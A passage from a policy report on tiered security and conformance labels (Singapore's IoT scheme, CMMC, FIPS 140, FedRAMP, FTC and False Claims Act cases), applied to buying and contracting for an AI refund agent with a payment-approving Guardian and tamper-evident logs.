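If 70 of 100 vendors have low costs, the strict label alone produces 7,000 points of protection. Adding the modest label reduces the total to 4,000, because those 70 vendors move down to it. If only 20 have low costs, adding it doubles the total from 2,000 to 4,000. The break-even share is 40%. If the low-cost vendors could meet the strict label for $20,000, they would keep it even with the modest label available, and adding the modest label would only increase total protection. A lower label is therefore most useful when the vendors it attracts could not have afforded the higher one.

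Fischer and Lyon's *Competing Environmental Labels* finds that when a campaigning organization and an industry group each set a standard, the environment can end up worse off than with the campaigners' label alone, even if both labels are always accurate. *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabels*, an earlier draft of their work on tiers, predicted that two competing bodies would each settle on a single pass mark. Most agent standards compete but have several levels anyway, perhaps because their publishers want adopters more than they want a strict label.

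*Fear of rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) examines sellers who apply for a high tier, fail, and settle for a lower one. Suppose 100 vendors hold the lower tier. Forty applied for it directly, and their products average 50 in quality. The other 60 failed at a higher tier first, and their products average 30. If the certifier keeps rejections secret, buyers can't tell the groups apart and will value every holder's product at the overall average of 38. The 40 vendors who never failed share the stigma, which gives them a reason to try for the higher tier too, and those who fail then further damage the lower tier's reputation.

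In the model, publishing rejections helps sellers but can leave buyers knowing less about quality. This could happen, for example, if vendors afraid of a public failure stop applying for the higher level, so nobody tests them against it. Agent schemes already differ in how visible rejections are. A rejected claim to an AGT level normally stays visible as a public pull request, while a company in AARM's registry without a conformance mark may have failed or may never have applied.

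Buyers can also give a boundary between two levels more weight than it deserves. *Tier count in traffic-light eco-labels* (Ansink and Klapwijk, 2026) models two products just either side of a new cutoff. Suppose two refund agents score 48 and 52 out of 100, a new boundary falls at 50, and the shop values each point at $100. The better agent is worth $400 more but costs $1,500 more. Under a single label, the shop would buy the cheaper one. With two levels, it knows that products average 25 in the lower level and 75 in the upper, a difference of 50 points or $5,000, so it pays the extra $1,500. The finer label is more accurate on average, but it causes this buyer to make a worse purchase. Vendors can make the problem worse by doing just enough to cross the boundary.

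Ansink and Klapwijk then ran a choice experiment with trash bags that carried either two-tier or three-tier labels. Adding a middle tier made people more likely to choose the top one, even though the top tier had the same colour on both labels. The extra tier also helped by making people rely less on price to judge how environmentally friendly a bag was. The experiment didn't test whether people ended up better off, and the model doesn't imply that more levels are generally harmful. Still, a sensible agent standard would put its boundaries where the protection changes a great deal, such as between a log that covers the amount of a refund and one that doesn't.

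### An identity display that few people missed

Extended Validation (EV) certificates, which include the legal identity check, were a large-scale test of whether ordinary people act on a higher tier. Until 2019, the major browsers displayed the organization's name and country beside the address. This display could protect customers only if they noticed when the name was missing from a page that should have had it.

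Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested whether people rely on a browser's display of the name of a website's owner. Google's Chrome browser kept the display for one group of users and removed it for another. Most measures of behaviour didn't change, although anyone who relied on the name should have hesitated when it vanished from their bank's page. The team also ran surveys with different designs for login pages, and none of the browsers' identity indicators was effective overall.

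Even an attentive customer could have misread the company name that browsers displayed for sites with an extended validation (EV) certificate. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained an EV certificate for it. A browser would then display the same name for his site as for Stripe, the well-known payments company. The certificate was accurate, since Carroll did own a company of that name, but a customer couldn't tell from the name whether this was the Stripe they knew.

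In slides for the study, Thompson and colleagues compare a car's "check engine" light with an imaginary "engine OK" light. Drivers notice when a warning light comes on, but few would notice that an "engine OK" light had gone out. Chrome was also moving away from reassuring indicators, and had already removed the word "Secure" from the address bar on encrypted pages. A shop's dashboard could likewise leave out the conformance badge and, when Audit is off, display "refund amounts are not in the protected log".

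A security team that buys software professionally will read a certificate more carefully than someone checking a bank balance would, but many businesses buying refund agents have no such team.

### Singapore's four levels

Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme has provided tiered security labels for consumer devices such as routers, cameras and smart locks since 2020. Each label carries one to four asterisks and a registration number. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CLS(IoT) for Consumers* sets out what each level adds. The agency's *CLS Full Product List* had 897 active and archived entries in early December 2026. The list gives each product's level but no totals, so the table counts the ten newest entries by level in early December and in mid-February.

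| Level | What it adds | Ten newest, February 2026 | Ten newest, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basics such as unique default passwords and software updates | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | All mandatory requirements of international standards | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | Secure design, and an approved laboratory's examination of the software | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Penetration tests by an approved laboratory | 0 | 2 |

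Fifteen of these 20 products are at Level 2, but ASUS makes 14 of the 15. The sample therefore mostly reflects one company's policy and is weak evidence that vendors in general go beyond the minimum. Nearly all 20 are routers or similar network equipment, and other devices may have a different pattern. The government must have better figures, since, according to Cybersecurity Magazine, it monitors whether labelled products are moving from lower levels to higher ones.

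Level 2 adds protections that the manufacturer declares, while Levels 3 and 4 add independent evidence from an outside laboratory's examination. The asterisks make the levels look like equal steps, so a buyer has to read the agency's website to learn which ones involve outside testing.

What a buyer can infer from a level also depends on which other products have it. The scheme is voluntary except for routers, which must meet Level 1 to be sold in Singapore, according to MDDI, the country's digital ministry. A Level 1 label on a camera sets it apart from cameras with no label, but on a router it shows only that the product is legal to sell. According to MDDI's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026), the minimum for routers will rise to Level 2 by the end of 2027 because Level 1 is insufficient against more sophisticated attacks. More than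 2,700 devices in Singapore, including routers, were infected in 2025. Once the rule changes, a Level 2 label will no longer help anyone choose a router, but every new router will be safer, which is more useful to most households than an informative label.

Elsewhere, Singapore's scheme depends on buyers knowing it exists. When it was fairly new, a survey reported by OpenGov Asia found that only half of adults knew about it. The rest couldn't treat a missing label as a bad sign, so Singapore was close to the example in which half the buyers are trusting.

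Levels with the same number don't match across borders either. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*, Singapore treats Germany's label as equal to its Level 2 and the middle level of South Korea's as equal to its Level 3. Japan's lowest level corresponds only roughly to Singapore's Level 1. A product with a Singapore label needs extra evidence for nine Japanese requirements, while most products going the other way need it for one. Governments needed formal agreements to establish these equivalents. Nobody has done the same for agent standards, although their lowest levels differ greatly.

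### What a claim should state

Singapore's labels are more useful than most because the registration number leads to a public record. The record for a TP-Link camera, Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *TP-Link InSight S425 4mm*, gives the model number, the level, and the dates of issue and expiry. The field for who assessed the product contains only a dash, so a buyer can see that no laboratory was involved.

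Specific facts can influence buyers as well as ratings do. *Stay Smart*, by the Behavioural Economics Team of the Australian Government, describes the choice between labelling a device's overall security and labelling one detail, such as how long it will receive updates. BETA (2025), the team's summary, reports an online shopping exercise that tested three labels on almost 6,000 people. A plain sentence guaranteeing security updates until a certain date made people 13% more likely to choose a device. Nobody was spending their own money, so the effect in a real shop could be smaller. But a buyer can understand a date without learning a rating scale, and can hold the manufacturer to it.

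A level can also mislead people about how much of a product it covers. *Security Update Labels* (2019) argues that certification levels are unsuitable for consumers partly for this reason, since a buyer may assume that the whole product has a certificate when only some components do. For an agent, the claim should therefore list the actions it covers. A claim that the shop could use would look something like this:

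| Field | Example for the refund agent | What the shop might otherwise assume |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, version and date of the text | ACS 0.1.0, text of June 2026 | That the claim includes the basic signature, which the May draft left out |
| Product version and actions covered | Version 4.2, card refunds only | That store credit also goes through the Guardian |
| Every profile, marked yes or no | Trace yes, Inspect no, Provenance no, Crypto yes, Audit yes | That an unnamed profile is present |
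| Whether each profile is in use | Crypto signs every refund decision | That supporting signatures means using them |
| Optional hooks | Memory no, subagents no | That the Guardian can reject a planted note |
| If the Guardian doesn't answer | Refunds stop | That every conformant product fails closed |
| Who checked, how and when | Vendor's own tests, 3 November 2026 | That someone independent examined it |
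| Expiry and current status | 2 February 2027, with a link to the live record | That an old claim still holds |

This table is useful mainly because it states each "no" explicitly. If every profile needs an answer, a vendor can't exploit trusting buyers by leaving one out, and the shop doesn't have to estimate how often vendors forget to mention Crypto. Software can enforce the rule by rejecting any claim with an empty field. It could also compare the claim with the list of profiles that the host sends when it connects, and warn the shop if Audit appears in only one of them.

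Machine-readable records need checking too. Singapore's entry for the ASUS BT7 gives an issue date of 12 November 2026 and an expiry date of 11 November 2026. The expiry year was presumably meant to be 2029. A person would guess this, but a program that checks dates would treat the label as already expired on the day it was issued.

As with security seals, a public list of missing protections would also help attackers. Vendors could reasonably show those fields only to customers and serious prospects, but they shouldn't be able to hide them from the shop that would bear the loss.

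All of this assumes that the vendor tells the truth, and the shop can't verify most of the fields before it buys. Grossman's paper also covers products whose quality becomes clear only later, for which a warranty can take the place of disclosure. A vendor confident that its agent won't pay $4,000 for a $40 kettle risks little by promising to cover the loss, so the shop can learn from a refusal just as it can from silence about a profile. A refusal is weaker evidence if the shop controls the payment credential or writes the Guardian's rules, because the vendor would then be insuring the shop's mistakes as well as its own.

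## How purchasing rules turn optional levels into requirements

A shop can refuse to buy any refund agent that lacks the Crypto and Audit profiles. Both remain optional under the Agent Control Standard (ACS), but a vendor that wants the shop's business has to supply them. Governments and large companies often buy this way. They set a required level based on the contract's risk, decide who must assess the supplier, and reject bids that fall short.

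The US Defense Department's standard contract terms include a blank for the required level of Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under the final rule in the Federal Register (2025), the contracting officer fills in the level for each contract. One officer can require Level 1 and another Level 2 without anyone changing the underlying standards.

A large buyer's requirement can make a protection worth building. Suppose adding the Crypto and Audit profiles costs a vendor $40,000, and each shop brings in $500 of profit a year. Losing one shop over the missing profiles wouldn't justify the expense. But losing a chain of 200 shops would cost the vendor $100,000 a year, so adding the profiles to keep the chain would pay for itself in about five months. The vendor's other customers may then get the profiles too, unless the vendor keeps them for a more expensive edition.

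### Self-attestation before CMMC

CMMC added few security requirements for most contractors. It was mainly meant to check whether they met the ones they already had. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, traces those requirements to 2016. Companies that hold non-public information about a federal contract must meet 15 basic requirements. Defense contractors that hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, must meet 110 requirements from the NIST standard SP 800-171.

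For years, a contractor accepted the 110 requirements by signing the contract, and the Pentagon rarely checked. In 2019 its Inspector General found that contractors weren't implementing them consistently. Some lacked basics such as strong passwords and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The Pentagon created CMMC in response and simplified it in 2024.

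| CMMC level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Assessor under the full rule | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year | No change |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or an accredited outside firm, every three years | The contractor only |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | The same 110, plus 24 | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years | Suspended |

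Under the full rule, a contractor could assess itself for Level 2 only if its controlled information wasn't related to defense. Otherwise it needed an outside assessor. The 110 requirements are the same either way, so a relying party can't tell from "Level 2" alone whether anyone independent has checked that the contractor meets them.

At every level, a company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. According to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, a Level 2 self-assessment lapses without this affirmation. A Level 2 contractor may leave some gaps open for up to 180 days if it scores at least 88 out of 110 and the gaps aren't in the most important requirements. Level 1 allows no such delay, presumably because its 15 requirements are basic.

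The buyer also has to choose the right level. A program manager chooses it based on the sensitivity of the data. CMMC's managers wanted 70% of the relevant purchasing staff to take a training course within a year, which meant about 113,000 people for the introductory course. GAO found that 267 had completed it by September 2025. Contractors have also complained that the Pentagon marks controlled information inconsistently, and a wrong label can put a contract at the wrong level.

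### The deadline of 10 November 2026

CMMC's first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. The second, due exactly a year later, would have brought in outside assessors for about 80,000 companies, according to Poireault's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (2026). The Pentagon suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026, so contractors were still assessing themselves when the November date passed. The suspension also stopped the Level 3 assessments, according to *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements, and the government can still assess selected companies.

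The Department of War's announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), blamed "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" for driving innovative companies out of defense work. Stone's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reports that industry executives had warned that the program was pushing out small suppliers. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports an estimate of more than $7 billion in compliance costs for small businesses.

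Some of that spending isn't a cost of CMMC, because contractors had already promised to meet the 110 requirements. A company that can't afford to meet them was breaking its contract before it was assessed. The assessment is a new cost, though, and about three-quarters of defense suppliers are small businesses. The Pentagon estimated in 2021 that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type.

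There were also too few assessors. Assessing 80,000 companies every three years means about 26,700 assessments a year. In December 2025 the program had 92 authorized assessment firms, so each would have had to complete about 290 a year, or more than one every working day. Another 28 firms were still being approved, but even with their help each firm would have had to complete about 220. GAO criticized the Pentagon for not documenting how it would handle a shortage. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the program.

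The Pentagon asked industry for advice, including on how to make better use of self-attestation, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's notice to small businesses. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that over half of the more than 1,100 responses supported the pause and some degree of reform. That isn't surprising, since many respondents would have had to pay for the assessments. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has the opposite interest, replied that there was "absolutely no substitute" for third-party verification.

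Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told a conference that "compliance doesn't equal security" and that the department wanted to move away from assessments at a single point in time. She also complained that CMMC ignored the machinery on suppliers' production lines. Both criticisms are reasonable, but dropping the outside assessment fixes neither problem. A self-assessment every three years also checks security at a single point in time, and it covers the same 110 requirements.

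*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) describes the best recent evidence about self-assessment, a survey of 302 contractors. Their average self-assessed score rose from 33 to 51 out of 110, while the share who were very or extremely confident in their score fell from 89% to 65%. Each unmet requirement lowers the score by one, three or five points, so contractors averaging 51 were failing at least about a dozen requirements. CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells help with compliance.

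The survey took place in May 2026, two months before the suspension, so the suspension can't have caused the loss of confidence. More likely, contractors expected an outside assessor in November and began to check their own answers more carefully. If so, the second phase had some effect before it began.

The requirement may even have continued to influence suppliers after it was cancelled. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most suppliers in a later survey either held Level 2 certification or were working towards it. Redspin, which ran the survey, is an assessor, and its respondents probably take certification more seriously than most suppliers do. Some suppliers will also have paid for most of the work by July, and others may expect the requirement to return. Davies promised to publish the reform task force's report, according to DefenseScoop's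 *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

A buyer can enforce a requirement only as far as it is willing to lose suppliers that don't meet it. The Pentagon could have refused bids from uncertified companies in November, but it would have had far fewer companies to buy from. A buyer that requires Crypto and Audit in its contract when only two vendors offer them has the same problem.

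### The levels other buyers chose

Other purchasing rules have lasted longer, usually because the buyer chose a level that many suppliers could reach.

FIPS 140, a US government standard for the parts of a product that perform encryption, has four levels. Level 1 requires correct, tested cryptography but little physical protection. Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible signs, Level 3 also requires the device to resist tampering, and Level 4 requires it to withstand more extreme attacks. Federal agencies must buy validated encryption for sensitive data but can choose the level. They usually accept Level 1 for ordinary software, while buyers of specialized key-storage hardware often want Level 3. Since 2023, the private body that sets rules for public certificates has required software publishers to keep their signing keys in hardware validated to at least Level 2 or an equivalent.

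Suppliers responded to FIPS 140 by separating the encryption from the rest of the product, so that laboratories had less to examine. Many products now have a "FIPS mode" that the customer must switch on. A buyer can therefore pay for validated encryption and run the product without it, just as a shop could buy an agent that supports Crypto but doesn't sign anything. Validation can also take more than a year, so when a vendor fixes a bug in the encryption code, the customer may have to choose for a while between the validated version and the fixed one.

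FedRAMP approves cloud services for US agencies. Traditionally it has had three levels, Low, Moderate and High, based on the harm that a breach could cause, and most approved services are at Moderate. Large cloud companies responded by building separate government editions, so their commercial customers didn't necessarily get the same protections. NIST recommends cryptographic protection of audit logs only for high-impact systems, so an agency could put a refund agent on a Moderate service and still have a log that the vendor could rewrite. In 2025 FedRAMP introduced a route called 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with security measurements that software can check repeatedly. Repeated checks suit agents better than a yearly document does, because agents change often.

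The British government has required Cyber Essentials for many central government contracts since 2014, mainly those that involve personal data or certain IT services. Buyers can demand Cyber Essentials Plus, which adds hands-on testing, when the risk is higher. Assessors issue roughly three basic certificates for every Plus. The basic certificate costs a small company a few hundred pounds, and a supplier can usually wait until it is about to receive the government's data before getting one, so losing bidders don't have to pay for it. Under CMMC, a company must have the required level by the time the Pentagon awards the contract.

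US federal purchasing rules and the European standard for public-sector websites both require Level AA, the middle level of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), and leave AAA optional. The guidelines recommend against requiring AAA for whole sites because some content can't meet it. Companies that sell to US agencies usually provide a report that states whether the product supports each criterion fully, partly or not at all. This report resembles the claim form suggested earlier for agents, and the accuracy of both depends on the supplier.

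Choosing WCAG's AA level hasn't made the web accessible. In 2025 the non-profit WebAIM scanned a million popular home pages and found detectable WCAG failures on 94.8% of them. Many of those sites face no purchasing rule, so the figure doesn't measure how government suppliers perform, but it shows that a widely accepted level achieves little without enforcement.

Open banking regulators went furthest, naming a strict profile and, in some countries, also requiring test results. Britain's largest banks adopted FAPI, the restrictive profile of OAuth, under an order from the competition regulator, and Australia wrote it into its rules on sharing consumer data. Brazil also required banks to be certified by the OpenID Foundation, and Brazilian institutions soon held a large share of all FAPI certificates. The banks run the Foundation's tests themselves and submit the logs, which keeps the cost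 down. A bank can't avoid a strict rule by taking its customers to another country, which gave regulators an advantage the Pentagon lacked.

### The attestation form

The US government has also retreated from a requirement that was much cheaper than CMMC. After attackers planted malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds, a 2021 executive order called for safer software purchasing. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency purchasing, then told agencies to use only software whose producer had attested to a set of secure development practices. A standard form followed in March 2024, which a senior executive at the producer signed to confirm, for example, that the company kept its development systems secure and tracked where its code came from.

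In January 2026, OMB withdrew the government-wide requirement. Its memo M-26-05 lets each agency decide what assurance it needs, based on its own risk assessment. An agency may still require the form or ask for a list of the software's components. OMB argued that the old policy was burdensome and put compliance ahead of real investment in security.

OMB's criticism of the form was partly justified, because producers normally submitted a signature without any evidence, and agencies learned little from it about a particular product. The form may still have changed some companies' behaviour, since executives tend to ask questions before they sign a statement to the government. By the earlier test for compliance theatre, it had value to the extent that it changed what companies did.

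The new policy could produce better rules, because an agency buying software for a power station can demand more than one buying a room-booking tool. But each agency now needs someone who can work out what to require. Suppliers may also have to complete a different questionnaire for each agency, which could cost them more than the single form did. A shared minimum with stricter requirements for risky purchases would probably have been better than either policy.

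### Insurers and multi-factor authentication

Insurers can impose conditions without any government rule. After a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021, many refused to sell cyber insurance to companies that didn't use multi-factor authentication, or charged them much more. Multi-factor authentication had been a recommended practice for years, but it became close to compulsory for companies that needed insurance to win contracts or satisfy a lender.

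The insurers asked more specific questions as they gained experience. A company that required multi-factor authentication only for email could truthfully say that it used it, even though an attacker could still log in remotely with a stolen password. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' questionnaires with their later claims and found that multi-factor authentication worked well only when a company used it for all remote logins, administrator accounts and sensitive data. An insurer that asks whether a refund agent has a Guardian should therefore also ask whether store credit goes through the Guardian.

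Insurers usually rely on a questionnaire, and they may relax their conditions when competition for customers increases. A shop therefore can't assume that an insured agent has been carefully inspected.

### Agents in purchasing rules

No government or large buyer appears to have named ACS, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit or any similar agent standard in a published purchasing rule. The international guidance on agents from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners is partly for government organizations, and it suggests that they consider removing a low-value process instead of giving it to an agent. But the guidance is advice, so a vendor doesn't automatically lose a sale by ignoring it.

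The closest thing to a purchasing rule is in the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which required the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, write it into contracts, and build on existing schemes such as CMMC where possible. The framework covers AI in general, and the suspension makes CMMC a less stable base for it. CMMC as it stands would be a poor fit for agents. It protects information on a contractor's systems, but a company could protect all of that information and still run an agent that pays $4,000 for a $40 kettle. The contract rule also excludes purchases made up only of off-the-shelf products.

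NIST may eventually give buyers something better to cite in contracts. In August 2025 it proposed a series of control overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. An overlay selects controls from NIST's security catalogue and adjusts them for a particular use. For a refund agent, it could require least privilege, cryptographic protection of logs and proof of who issued each decision, all of which are already in the catalogue. Federal agencies routinely use the catalogue, so they could add an overlay to a contract without setting up a new certification scheme.

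At the start of 2026, NIST was still circulating outlines and early drafts of the overlays. It launched a wider initiative on agent standards in February, but in the autumn its work on how agents prove their identity and get permission still consisted of general principles. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a blog series on the subject, came out in late October. Design principles are only a step towards the testable requirements that a contract needs.

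Until then, a buyer who wants the stronger protections has to write them into the contract.

### A clause for the refund agent

The shop's clause could be fairly short. "Payment" here means any refund, store credit or other transfer of value.

> 1. **Version and profiles.** The Agent shall conform to ACS 0.1.0, in the June 2026 text attached to this contract, and use the Provenance, Crypto and Audit profiles for every Payment.
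> 2. **Failure.** The Agent shall make no Payment unless the Guardian has allowed it. This applies if the Guardian is unreachable, returns an error or refuses the session.
> 3. **Limits.** The Buyer shall issue a payment credential that cannot refund more than the price of the original order. The Supplier shall use no other credential for Payments.
> 4. **Evidence.** The Supplier shall have the Guardian sign each decision, send the Buyer the final hash of each session when it ends, and keep the full requests for two years.
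> 5. **Testing.** The Supplier shall pass the attached tests before launch, every three months, and before using any new model, instructions, tool or credential for Payments. An assessor acceptable to the Buyer shall carry out the first test and one each year. The Buyer shall receive all results, including failures.
> 6. **Equivalents.** The Supplier may replace a named profile with another protection that passes the same tests.

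A lawyer would need to adapt the clause and add what happens if the supplier breaks it. The attached tests matter more than the wording. They should include switching the Guardian off, connecting a host that offers only the core, altering a saved request to see whether the hashes reveal the change, and asking for store credit instead of a refund. In each payment test, the shop should check its bank and store-credit accounts as well as the agent's log.

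The first item attaches the text because the core's requirements changed between May and June 2026. It includes the words "in use" because the Crypto profile requires only support for public-key signatures. For Provenance, the shop also has to write the Guardian's rule on approvals.

The third item puts a duty on the buyer. It's the cheapest protection in the clause, but it covers store credit only if the shop sets a similar limit in the system that issues the credit.

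The last item keeps the clause from excluding a vendor with a better design. It also reduces the shop's dependence on ACS, which is new and may change. But someone has to judge whether the replacement is equivalent, and a small shop may have to pay for that advice.

### The cost to small suppliers

Suppose the profiles cost a vendor $40,000 to build and last three years, or about $13,300 a year. The vendor also runs 12 tests a year, four scheduled and eight after changes, at $3,000 each. The total is about $49,300 a year. A vendor with 1,000 customers can recover that by charging each about $49 a year. A vendor with ten would have to charge each about $4,930, more than the shop would lose to one $4,000 fraud.

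Most of that cost comes from the tests, so automating them makes sense. If software runs all the tests and an outside assessor repeats them once a year for $3,000, the yearly total falls to about $16,300, plus the cost of running the software. The vendor with ten customers would then need about $1,630 from each. This may still be too much for a shop that issues a few small refunds a week, but it would be reasonable for one whose agent could lose thousands of dollars overnight.

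The cost would fall further if agent frameworks supplied tested signatures and request hashes. A small vendor would then only have to show that it had connected them properly and that the money couldn't be reached without them. FedRAMP works similarly for a small software company that runs its product on an already approved cloud service.

A buyer can also match the clause to the risk. For an agent that can pay out at most $100 a day, the shop could keep the rules on failure and limits but accept the vendor's own test results instead of an outside assessor's. For an agent with larger powers, the shop should apply the rule on failure from the start, but it could borrow CMMC's idea of a 180-day grace period to give a small vendor time to add Provenance, while a person approves any refund above the order total.

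A single shop will often have to accept the vendor's standard terms, but the shopping platforms and payment processors that the agents connect to have enough customers to insist on changes. A processor could make part of the clause a condition for any agent that issues refunds through its system, much as Google and Yahoo did with DMARC. Unlike them, it should require that the protections be switched on. It would also need to announce the deadline well ahead and make sure there are enough assessors by then.

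## What the law makes of a conformance claim

If a vendor breaks that clause and its agent pays $4,000 for a $40 kettle, the shop can sue for breach of contract. A shop without such a clause may have only a web page that calls the product "ACS-conformant". Those words may still be deceptive advertising, or they may make a bill to the government fraudulent. In Europe, a product that conforms to certain standards is also presumed to meet the law, but ACS isn't one of those standards.

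### When a true claim misleads

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. The company need not have intended to mislead anyone.

In 2014 the FTC settled with TRUSTe, the seal company from Edelman's study. TRUSTe had promised to recheck every certified site each year, and the FTC alleged that it skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe gave sites the means to deceive their visitors. TRUSTe had supplied privacy policy wording that called it a non-profit, and it kept recertifying sites that used this wording after it became a for-profit company in 2008. It paid $200,000 to settle, less than $200 for each missed check. A certifier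 of agents could face the first charge if it skipped its quarterly tests, and the second if it gave vendors an inaccurate sentence to put beside the badge.

In 2025, the FTC issued an order against GoDaddy, a large web hosting company that had advertised its strong security. GoDaddy had also said that it complied with Privacy Shield, a framework for moving personal data from Europe to the United States. The FTC alleged that the company lacked basic protections such as multi-factor authentication and adequate monitoring, and that attackers broke into its hosting service several times.

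In another case that year, the FTC alleged that accessiBe falsely claimed its plug-in could make any website conform to a technical standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. accessiBe had to pay $1 million. According to Mondaq's *Federal Trade Commission Orders accessiBe to Pay $1M for Misleading Claims*, the order also covers promises of continued compliance, which matter for agents because agents change so often. accessiBe's customers were businesses, so the FTC protects businesses as well as consumers from false conformance claims.

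All three companies allegedly said something false. It is harder to decide whether "ACS-conformant" is deceptive when the product meets the core and the buyer assumes that it does more. A literally true statement can be deceptive under US law. Kraft advertised that it made each of its cheese slices from five ounces of milk. That was true, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium, and the advertisements implied that a slice had as much calcium as the milk. An appeals court upheld the FTC's order against Kraft in 1992. The FTC's guides on environmental marketing warn that a seal may suggest a general benefit unless it states the basis for the award. A small shop could easily read "conformant" as a similarly general claim.

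The vendor has a reasonable defence. ACS is public, it defines conformance, and the vendor met the definition. The FTC considers how the intended audience would understand a claim, and a security engineer would know to ask about profiles. If vendors had to disclose every option they left out, those that adopted a standard would have to publish a list of their products' weaknesses, and competitors that adopted none would not.

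A bare claim of conformance is probably lawful on a data sheet for security engineers. It is probably deceptive on a page for small shops that also promises "a tamper-proof record of every refund", if the protected log doesn't cover the amounts. Most real claims fall between these two. A survey of what buyers understood could decide such a case, as could the vendor's sales emails if they show that customers kept making the same mistake and nobody corrected it. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the question for an agent standard. The shop can't sue under the FTC Act, but some state laws let business customers sue over deceptive claims.

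### When the government pays the bill

The False Claims Act dates from the Civil War, when suppliers were cheating the Union Army. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not an honest mistake. A private person with inside knowledge can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps between 15% and 30% of the recovery.

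The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) counts seven cybersecurity settlements under the Act in 2025. The table lists seven from that year and two from 2026.

| Company | Date | Amount | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Net Federal Services | February 2025 | $11.3 million | It certified its security while failing to find and fix known flaws on time |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | It reported a score of 104 out of 110, and waited almost a year to correct it after a consultant found a score of −142 |
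| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Raytheon didn't meet security requirements in defense contracts between 2015 and 2021 |
| Illumina | July 2025 | $9.8 million | It sold agencies gene sequencers with insecure software and said the software followed recognized security standards |
| Aero Turbine and Gallant | July 2025 | $1.75 million | Aero Turbine lacked required controls, and a foreign software company got access to sensitive files |
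| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | It reported a score of 98 for a system that didn't exist as described |
| Swiss Automation | December 2025 | About $420,000 | It poorly protected technical drawings of parts for defense customers |
| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | It gave itself a perfect score, and government assessors found a negative one |
| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | $2.04 million | A business unit didn't meet the security requirements of a defense contract |

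These are settlements, so no court found the allegations true. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims with PE Firm and Government Contractors* notes that Illumina's settlement included no finding of liability.

According to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026), LOGZONE claimed all 110 points in its self-assessment, but a government audit in 2024 put its score below zero. Each unmet requirement lowers the score by at most five points, so LOGZONE must have failed at least 23 of the 110 requirements. The Honeywell case involved the same requirements, and the Department of Justice's *Honeywell Settlement Agreement* (2026) covers claims for payment from April 2020 to the end of 2023.

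The government doesn't need to show that anyone broke in. As Hogan Lovells describes it, the government argues that the company promised certain protections and took the money without providing them. A new owner can also inherit the liability. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, notes that Nightwing did so by buying Raytheon's cybersecurity business, although the alleged conduct had ended years before. But a company that reports itself can get credit for doing so, as Aero Turbine and its investor Gallant did.

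Suppose a federal agency pays $20,000 a month for an agent under a contract that requires the ACS Crypto and Audit profiles. The vendor sends twelve invoices knowing that Audit is off. If the missing protection made the service worth $100,000 less, the vendor would owe three times that, or $300,000, in damages. Penalties at the 2025 minimum of about $14,000 per claim would add $168,000. An engineer who reported this could receive between $70,000 and $140,000 of the $468,000 total. The Act therefore gives people who work for the vendor a reason to report violations that an outside tester might never find.

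If the contract had required only "ACS conformance", the same product would probably have satisfied it, and the invoices would have been truthful. The Act makes breaking a promise expensive, but it doesn't add profiles that the contract leaves out.

A vendor could also argue that the missing profile made no difference to the agency. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a company can commit fraud by billing the government while hiding its violation of a requirement, but only if the requirement matters to the government's decision to pay. If officials regularly pay despite knowing about violations, that is strong evidence that the requirement doesn't matter. Defense contractors could cite the years in which the Pentagon rarely checked their security, although courts have had few chances to rule on this argument because companies usually settle. Contractors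 still risk fraud liability while CMMC's outside assessments are suspended, because they must still give the government an honest score.

### The standards that create a presumption

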